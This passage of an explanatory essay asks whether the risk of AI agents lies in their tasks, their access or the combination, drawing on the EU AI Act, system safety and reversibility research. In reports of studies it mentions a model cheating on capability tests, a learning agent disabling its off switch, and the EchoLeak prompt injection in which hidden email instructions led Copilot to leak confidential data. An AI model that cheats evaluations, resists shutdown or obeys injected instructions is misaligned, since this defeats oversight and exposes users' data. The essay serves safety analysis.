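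Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers made these changes partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

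The amendment kept purpose as the basis of classification and gave it a larger role. A component now has a "safety function" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component meant only for convenience, automation or efficiency has no safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

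An agent's permissions play no direct part in the Annex III test. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk whether it can only read applications or can also send rejections and edit staff records. Agents that pay suppliers, migrate an ordinary company's database or answer routine email would usually fall outside the high-risk class, even with powerful credentials. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of uses, a finance agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, and an IT agent does if it works on critical infrastructure.

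That result makes sense because the high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can lose its own money in a serious accident without anyone's rights being at stake. The Act therefore shows that lawmakers found purpose a workable basis for deciding which systems need more scrutiny, but it is not evidence that purpose predicts accidents like the one at Railway.

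Permissions matter more once a system is high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance. Nannini and colleagues infer from this general requirement that a high-risk agent's tools must exclude any capability it does not need, because an instruction in its prompt is not a security control. The Act itself sets no rule of least privilege for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and calls the Commission's thinking about them "only preliminary". It does mention tool use, but as a factor in deciding whether the underlying model poses a systemic risk.

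Some of the features that make tasks hazardous appear in Article 7, which lists what the Commission must consider before adding uses to Annex III. One criterion, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The copy of the Act published by the software consultancy INNOQ also lists the nature and amount of data a system processes, how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it. These last criteria come close to describing access, but the Commission applies them to a kind of use, not to one company's configuration.

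CERNAI objects that general-purpose agents do not fit this scheme, because any purpose specific enough to support a risk assessment would misdescribe them. The European Commission responds that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, it will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This closes a loophole, but a purpose that covers nearly everything is little help in assessing any particular job. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers should first list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and much of that list describes the agent's access.

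### Inherently safer design

A hazardous task can itself be made safer. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, made this argument about chemical plants in a 1978 article called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Four years earlier, a cloud of cyclohexane had escaped from a plant at Flixborough in England and exploded, killing 28 people. Kletz wanted engineers to remove hazards where they could before adding equipment to control them, because alarms and relief valves can fail. A plant might keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one or run the process under milder conditions. This approach became known as inherently safer design.

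An email agent is less dangerous if it drafts replies instead of sending them. Similarly, an agent that tidies a database can mark records for deletion, which hides them from users, and leave a separate program to erase them 30 days later. A payment agent can prepare a batch of transfers for an accountant to release. People who favour the task view can cite these examples because changing the job reduced the danger, but so can people who favour the access view, because each agent also lost a permission.

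Whether the example supports the task view or the access view depends on whether the redesigned job is still the same task. Suppose a manager wants an agent to answer customers overnight, when no staff are at work. An agent that can only write drafts cannot complete that task, because customers would have to wait until morning for a reply. If the manager settles for drafts, the company has adopted a different and less hazardous task, and the task view is right about where the risk lay. Now suppose the manager only wanted to save staff the trouble of writing, and staff were always going to read each reply before it went out. The access view is right in this case, because the task only ever required drafting and permission to send was excess access.

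Deletion works the same way. If a shop wants discontinued products off its website, the agent only needs to hide them. But if a customer has exercised a legal right to have her personal data erased, hiding the record is not enough, and the agent or someone else still has to delete it.

The test is whether the person who set the task would have accepted the redesigned result as complete, given what they wanted beforehand. Removing the permission lowers the expected loss by the same amount whichever side is right.

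The answer still matters because it determines who has to agree to the change. A security team can remove excess access without the person who wanted the work losing anything. Changing the task means that person gives something up, such as replies at night, so someone responsible for the work has to decide whether the added safety is worth the loss.

The Commission has had to draw a similar line. A provider can exempt a system that does not profile people from the high-risk class by showing, for example, that it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for someone else's assessment. Adding a human to the process is not enough to qualify. Preparatory work also loses the exemption if its output materially influences the examination of an individual case. An agent that drafts decisions on benefit claims for an official to sign would presumably lose the exemption, because the official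 starts from the agent's answer. On that reading, restricting an agent to drafting often leaves its purpose unchanged and only adds an approval step.

Redesign can also move a hazard instead of removing it. A chemical plant that stores less may need more deliveries by road. Staff who release an agent's drafts may stop reading them carefully, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment apparently did with permission requests. The program that erases marked records still has permission to delete. However, a fixed rule is easier to predict than an agent, and the 30 days give people time to notice a mistake. A deployer therefore has to add up the expected loss over the whole process, including the parts handed to people and other programs.

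### The same request in different environments

The task view is weakest on requests that are harmless in one environment and ruinous in another. For example, the deployments at the two companies with the broken service in a test environment differed only in the agents' credentials. Classifying them by task would put both in the same low-risk class and couldn't explain why the second company stood to lose so much more.

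In other cases, defenders of the task view can fairly reply that the task label was too short. "Delete the inactive accounts" is a minor chore on a games website, but in a hospital an inactive account might contain a former patient's records. A fuller description would include what the accounts hold and who relies on them, which are facts about the work itself. But it can't fairly include the agent's credentials, because the task would then contain the access configuration and the task view would be true by definition.

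A good description of the task can help a company before it decides whether to use an agent. It can show, for example, that paying suppliers will carry substantial risk under any permissions, so the company can redesign the job or keep it with people. A short label is probably much less useful for predicting incidents, since "IT operations" covers both restarting a test service and retiring a production database. The label is most predictive when the request itself names the harmful step, as it does in some sessions of controlled incident rebuilds, but most people who request a repair do not ask the agent to delete anything.

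Even a full description can go out of date. Suppose an agent is due to migrate a database on Monday, when the company has a tested backup. The migration is postponed to Tuesday, and the backup fails overnight. The task and the agent's permissions have not changed, but a mistake that would have taken an afternoon to fix could now permanently destroy every record.

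## The case that risk belongs to the combination

The migration became far more dangerous between Monday and Tuesday, although only the backup had changed. Some people conclude from cases like this that harm comes from how the task, the access, the environment and the model combine, and that neither a task nor an access configuration has a risk of its own. They argue that scoring any one of the four alone is therefore a mistake.

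### Accidents in which no part failed

This view comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole plants, aircraft and organisations. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, uses the example of a valve. An engineer can work out a valve's reliability, the probability that it behaves as specified, but its safety depends on the rest of the plant. A component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, one that arises from the interaction of the parts.

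She retells an accident that Kletz described at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that after any fault the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, when it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, and more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

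Leveson attributes such accidents to missing constraints. Nothing in the reactor's design prevented it from having fresh catalyst and little cooling at the same time. She also distrusts the idea of a root cause, because an investigator can always trace events further back and often stops on reaching someone to blame. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, meaning a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that each fully account for the turn, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, the airline's training and a mismatch between the paper chart and the computer.

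*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises a related theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought that two features together make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means the parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means a change in one part rapidly affects the others. In a system with both, small failures combine and spread before the operators can work out what is happening. He concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that people should not build the ones whose accidents would be extremely serious.

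Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They agree with Perrow that adding safety devices can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so they can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Railway similarly loosened the coupling between agents and live data by making deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours.

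### Three groups of causes in agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply this way of thinking to agents. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- *System factors* are the developer's choices, which stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools).
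- *Contextual factors* belong to a particular deployment. They include how someone defined the task, which tools the agent has and what information it reads.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

The groups form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come closest to the harm. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the instructions, an attacker could put text in an inbox that Copilot read, and the model either mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied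 anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which, because the public accounts did not include the logs.

Task definition and excess tool access both fall in this scheme's contextual group, so they are not competing explanations. However, its entries for the task cover vague instructions, tight limits and conflicting goals, all of which make a task hard to do properly. It has no entry for a clear task in which a small mistake by the agent would do great damage. Ezell and colleagues accept that the groups overlap, and advise analysts to use whichever category helps them find a remedy. That is sensible for an investigator with several possible fixes, but it does not show how much each factor contributed.

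### Why factors that multiply have no fixed shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that this question has no answer for some causes. He imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

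Lewontin was writing about genes and environment. Scientists knew they could not say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes, so they asked how much of the *variation* in height between people was associated with genetic differences. The usual method, analysis of variance, divides the variation in a population into shares for each factor and for their interaction. Lewontin objected that the result is "local", meaning that it depends on which genes and environments are common in the population studied. If everyone lives in the same environment, the environment's share is zero, however strongly the environment affects height.

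The same thing happens with agents. Here are invented expected losses for four deployments, in thousands of dollars a year:

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 1 | 10 |
| Hazardous task | 20 | 200 |

A firm that gives every agent broad access sees losses of 10 or 200, depending on the task, so the task explains all of the variation. Another firm that runs only hazardous tasks sees losses of 20 or 200, depending on access, so access explains all of it. Both firms have measured correctly, but the first would be wrong to infer that access is unimportant, because narrowing it would cut the loss on each hazardous task from 200 to 20. A firm with equal numbers of all four deployments would attribute about 40% of the variance to the task, 33% to access and 27% to the interaction between them.

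Dividing the loss of a single agent between task and access works no better. Moving from the safest deployment to the most dangerous raises the loss by 199. Changing the task first adds 19 and then widening access adds 180, whereas widening access first adds only 9 and then changing the task adds 190. In the most dangerous deployment, narrowing access alone would prevent 90% of the loss, and switching to a routine task alone would prevent 95%. These figures total 185% because either change would prevent much of the same loss. Averaging the two orders would give each factor a share, but the firm would not save that amount by changing either one.

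Lewontin allows an exception when the effects of the factors add up, because each then has the same effect whatever the level of the other. The invented losses meet this condition on a logarithmic scale, since broad access always multiplies the loss by 10 and a hazardous task always multiplies it by 20. If real deployments behaved like this, a deployer could score task and access separately and multiply the scores, so the claim that no factor can be scored alone would be too strong. The shares of variance would still change from firm to firm, and a deployer would still need to know the task to work out how much narrower access saves, which is 9 on a routine task and 180 on a hazardous one.

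The claim holds in full only if the multipliers change with the combination, and sometimes they should. Suppose an agent migrating a database also has permission to make backups. It can finish the migration without one, so the permission counts as excess access. But if the agent copies the old tables before removing them, this excess access lowers the expected loss. For an agent that translates memos, the same permission would only add ways to go wrong, such as copying private records to the wrong place. Removing a permission can never raise the cap on harm, but it can raise the expected loss. A defender of least privilege could reply that a separate program should make the copy. That is probably the better design, but a deployer has to consider the task and the access together to see the need for it.

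A weakness of the example is that "broad" and "hazardous" are labels rather than measurable factors. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises some of Lewontin's own examples for failing to separate effects from measurable factors. A firm that knows it loses ten times as much under broad configurations still has to find out which credential causes the extra losses.

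### Is safety a property of the model?

A rival view holds that the model's dispositions matter most because, whatever the task and the access, an agent does harm only if its model selects a harmful action. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. AISI warns that a model that pursues a goal by unauthorised means may also cause harm in deployment. Developers also have a practical reason to focus on the model, because one improvement in training reaches every deployment that uses it.

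In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that safety is a property of the model. They point out that the text of a phishing email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly lie outside the model, in email scanners for example.

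Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. With agents, how strongly it applies depends on what the agent can find out. If an agent can look up whether a volume belongs to the live product but deletes it without checking, a more careful model would have prevented the loss. If nothing the agent can read distinguishes the live volume from the test one, even a careful model could avoid the mistake only by refusing to delete anything or by asking a person.

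A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they do not consider work on models useless and name exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. The developer Anthropic takes a similar position in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), which says that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and environment together. The remaining dispute is whether someone can measure a model's safety once and rely on the result everywhere.

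*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, asking questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in the results. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate workers. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, though the average change across models was 0.4 points. Scaffolds can thus explain little of the overall variance yet have large, opposite effects on individual models, much as Lewontin had warned. Map-reduce often dropped the multiple-choice options from the workers' questions, so some of the change may come from the measurement rather than the models' behaviour. The experiment also did not vary access to anything valuable.

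Other results favour the model view. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under many test conditions. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, whereas the rank of a model adapted for finance ranged across nine places. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the identity of the tested model explained more of the variation than the models used to run and grade the tests, whichever group of models the researchers included. Some models therefore seem safer than others across a wide range of tests, though test scores don't measure how often incidents happen. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 2% of the variation in rebuilt incidents to the model, against 18% to the root cause and 75% to the particular replication. That 2% also depends on which models were tested. It describes five current models and would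 probably grow if the study added a much more reckless one.

Better models can also lead deployers to grant more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely. It says training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do has grown. A company comparing its old and new agents might therefore see little change in losses and wrongly conclude that neither the model nor the access mattered. Models may also differ in how readily they use privileges they don't need, but this can do harm only if a deployer has granted those privileges.

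### Does "it depends on everything" guide anyone?

The obvious objection to the view that risk belongs to the combination of task and access is that it is true but useless. If every deployment is a unique combination, deployers can't learn from each other's incidents and have no idea where to start.

But the view does predict a large interaction between task and access. If someone varies the two separately, broad access should add far more loss to hazardous tasks than to routine ones. In the invented example, it adds 180 to the hazardous task and 9 to the routine one. If experiments found about the same increase for every task, access would have a risk of its own and the view would be wrong.

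It also predicts that the task will matter more in surveys of firms that differ mostly in their tasks, and that access will matter more in surveys of firms that differ mostly in access. This is weaker evidence, because almost any disagreement between surveys would fit the prediction, including disagreement due to chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an example of a chance disagreement. Among seven models, those that did better on one agent-safety measure tended to do worse on another, with a rank correlation of -0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Controlled experiments that vary both factors are therefore a better test than comparing surveys.

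Leveson's *STPA Handbook* also describes a system safety procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and work out how those actions could happen. In the database migration, removing the old tables is safe while a working backup exists and unsafe otherwise. The analysts would therefore add a constraint that would have stopped Tuesday's migration: no person or software may remove the old tables until someone has successfully restored that day's backup.

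*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends STPA for advanced AI because filters, monitoring and incident response can interact in ways that nobody would notice by studying each alone. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites a study in which STPA found causes that less structured analysis may miss, but the paper does not compare STPA with other frameworks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls it an open question whether Leveson's accident model will be as useful for AI as for other systems. STPA produces constraints, not probabilities, so a company cannot use it to determine which of two deployments has the lower expected loss.

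A company with hundreds of agents could not repeat such an analysis every time a backup failed, but it could start with the agents that combine hazardous tasks with broad access. In the invented example, with equal numbers of all four deployments, those agents account for 87% of the total expected loss.

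## Whether an action can be undone depends on the action and on its setting

Irreversibility is the task view's main example of a hazard that belongs to the work itself. The failed backup in the migration example complicates this, because the company could have repaired the same botched migration on Monday but not on Tuesday. Judging how much of the hazard is inherent requires knowing who, if anyone, can restore the earlier state and how much time and money that would take.

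### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Some of the clearest definitions of a reversible action come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A robot that knocks a puck off its table can't continue practising until someone puts the puck back. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem by training two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One does the task and the other returns the robot to its starting state. Before each action, the program estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. In the simplest version, this estimate is the probability that the robot will get back to its starting state. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over before the robot acts. In a small simulated grid, raising the minimum estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without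 adding to the steps needed to solve the task.

Eysenbach and colleagues could not check whether some other policy could have escaped from a given state, so they called a state irreversible if the reset policy failed to get back from it after a fixed number of attempts. Under this definition, irreversibility depends partly on the robot's skill, and a state that counts as irreversible early in training may not later.

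Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, removed the dependence on skill by considering the best possible policy. They defined the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$ under any policy. An action is irreversible if the earlier state has a reachability of zero afterwards.

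Even this definition depends on access, because the maximum covers only the actions available to the agent. Suppose an agent can delete records and restore them from a backup. If the deployer removes its permission to restore, deletion becomes irreversible for the agent, although an administrator could still reverse it.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted to penalise side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands in its way. The obvious penalty, based on whether the robot can still return to the earlier state, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. A robot that has broken one therefore has no reason to spare the rest. Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many options the agent has lost:

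$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, $s_t$ is the current state, and $s'_t$ is a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The formula averages, over every state in $S$, how much less reachable that state is from the current state than from the baseline.

Suppose a room has two vases, the robot's position is ignored and $\gamma_r$ is 1. There are four states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. A robot that has broken nothing can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 0.75.

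The program weighs this penalty against the reward for the task, so it can still allow irreversible actions that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that can cross a room without breaking a vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. This example supports the task view, because no choice of tools or backups would make breaking the eggs reversible.

The choice of baseline also matters. In one of their test environments, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer will otherwise eat it and make the starting state unreachable. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent skipped its last action, the agent has no reason to prevent changes that other people make.

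Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward for goal $i$ that the agent could still earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Relative reachability is a special case in which each goal is to reach one particular state. Turner and colleagues also penalised gains in ability, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue most goals.

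The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. But an agent that learned this way without a model of its environment still disabled its off switch, because it compared each action with only one step of inaction and so missed the delayed effect.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varied how easily mistakes become permanent in eight simulated robot manipulation settings. As irreversible outcomes became more common, robots that had to reset themselves got stuck and stopped learning, while robots that received an outside reset after each attempt kept improving. A state the robot could not undo itself was therefore still reversible if someone else could restore the environment.

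### Classes of action for language-model agents

A company's computer systems have too many possible states to list, so researchers studying language-model agents usually classify actions instead. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged. Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can make up for them, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. Irreversible actions, such as settling a financial transaction or deleting unique data without a backup, have no adequate compensation.

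Zhai and colleagues then define the reversibility ratio of a task $T$:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools in } A_T}{\text{number of tools in } A_T}$$

This ratio measures the access configuration, although Zhai and colleagues call it a "structural property" of the task. $A_T$ is the set of tools available for the task, so a deployer can change the ratio without changing the task. Zhai and colleagues did this in their benchmark for three jobs, one of them arranging travel. They set the ratio for each job at 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 by enabling different tools.

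The ratio is also crude because it counts every tool once. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.9, even if it only ever sends email. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of $n$ steps should contain at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions with unavoidable costs on average. That holds only if the agent uses the tools that carry these costs at least in proportion to their number.

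They argue more persuasively that a better model can't unsend an email. Once the agent has done something the user didn't want, how hard it is to correct depends on the tools, and the way to make it easier is, for example, to add a cancellation function or move the irreversible step to the end. A better model would be less likely to send the email in the first place, but the loss would be the same if it did.

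Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes in *Can You Undo It?* and apply them to 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | 31 |
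| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act without approval | 115 |

An action can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible for the action can restore that state without help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change might provide the full record even when nobody has permission to restore anything.

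A deployer can often arrange the recording and the permission in advance. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let deployers move some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state before the tool runs. If the save fails, the action keeps its original class. They don't allow this for disclosure, because outsiders still know what they have read after the earlier state is restored.

More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4, but the labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and a tool's default class reflects its broadest possible effect. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the registry for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry labels restorable, yet Sufi put only two tools in that class. He is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so he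 was not an independent judge and the match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and on the kind of text field in the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tabs and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers unless something else had saved it. The registry gives closing a tab a single class, R3, although its effects ranged from fully recoverable to apparently permanent.

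Waghmare and Sufi also checked whether their system would have paused agents before harmful actions. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and found 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that requires approval for writing but not for reading would have paused 18 of these actions, while their own system would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule's 1,895.

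All 11 extra cases depended on how the system treated web reading. A request for a page can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so the system treated a fetch as a possible disclosure once the agent had read any data. When it treated fetches as ordinary reads instead, the count fell back to 18. The improvement came from recognising that a fetch can leak data, not from distinguishing more finely between actions that people can undo. The replay also can't show whether the person asked for approval would have refused.

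### Restoring data without losing later work

Carelessly restoring a complete backup can erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then simulated a colleague's edit to a different paragraph. In all four versions of the file, restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's change and the colleague's. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's change. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

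They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. In Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit removed a colleague's later commit instead. These were small tests on invented data, with no simultaneous edits, but the mistake is the one Krakovna and colleagues identified with the sushi. An agent or administrator that treats the starting state as the right one will undo other people's legitimate changes.

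A safer approach is to keep the agent's changes separate from everyone else's until someone has checked them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a filesystem built to do this. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. YoloFS sits between the agent and the real disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it from the agent. This is called staging. The agent can't commit staged changes to the real disk itself. At the end of the session, the user reviews them and either commits or discards them.

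YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot. It can also undo that return, because YoloFS keeps the history the agent abandoned.

Existing tools do only part of this job. Git tracks selected files inside a project, often leaves out secrets and large files, and keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete. ZFS, a filesystem with built-in snapshots, can roll back a whole disk, but doing so may discard the user's unrelated work. OverlayFS, which Linux uses to stage changes on top of an existing disk, combines all the changes in one layer, which makes it difficult to undo a single command. Stacking a new layer for each snapshot slows OverlayFS down, and in Zhong and colleagues' tests it failed at about 50 layers.

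To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the remaining three, the damage was still staged, so the user could reject it.

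Those three tasks show why being able to undo an action isn't enough. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. Recovery depends on detection, as in Nagaraj and Lee's formula. The experiment did not test whether users would catch what the agent had missed. They might do better with a list of changed files than with a cryptic command, but they could also approve the list without reading it. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an odd change easier to spot.

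Staging did not make ordinary work harder. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the number of times the user had to respond from 0.9 per task to 0.4. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did as well without YoloFS, with a 100% success rate and 0.4 responses per task, because it could write freely inside the project and asked only when a command had to run outside its sandbox.

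The results suggest that deleting a file is not inherently irreversible. The request, the model and the command were the same in both settings, but the damage was permanent without YoloFS and easy to reverse with it. An agent that has read a secret key can't unread it, however, so YoloFS has to block or ask about sensitive reads before they happen. YoloFS covers only files, and Zhong and colleagues say that databases, web applications and other services need their own protection.

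### Compensation

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a later action may still compensate for the harm. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money, but it doesn't erase the original charge or the days the customer spent without the money. In 1987, database researchers worked out a systematic way to use compensation. They split a long job into small transactions, each with its own compensating transaction, and called the arrangement a saga.

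*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. If step $T_j$ of a job fails, the system runs the compensating steps $C_{j-1}, \dots, C_1$ for the steps already completed, starting with the most recent. For example, if agents have booked a hotel and then a train, and the flight booking fails, the system cancels the train and then the hotel. It also records the dependencies between steps, so it can work out what a failure affects without relying on the model's memory.

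A saga gives up some of the guarantees of an ordinary database transaction, so other people can see and act on its intermediate results. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee or may already have turned away another guest. Chang and Geng describe the outcome as a "coherently compensated return" to the original state, but the hotel and the guest might not agree that the original state has been restored.

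The difference between restoration and compensation can be very small. When Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted a certain kind of table in SQLite, a small database program, an empty internal table remained. Hardly anyone would mind, but the database was not exactly as before, so the deletion counts as compensation.

SagaLLM lets agents act and repairs the results if something fails. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. People write down in advance which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, compensation loses points for whatever it fails to recover, and an irreversible step or an effect on the outside world scores 0. The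 lowest step score becomes the overall score, which makes sense because the whole sequence fails if one step is impossible. Three steps scoring 0.99, 0.95 and 0.81 give an overall score of 0.81, which just passes the threshold of 0.80, whereas adding an email to a stranger would reduce it to 0.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models in three industries. Task success improved in eight of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where success rose by 11 to 18 percentage points for four of the six models. But these gains may have little to do with reversibility. On airline tasks with one model, a version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses helped about as much as the full version, even though it had no inverses to use and therefore blocked almost every change.

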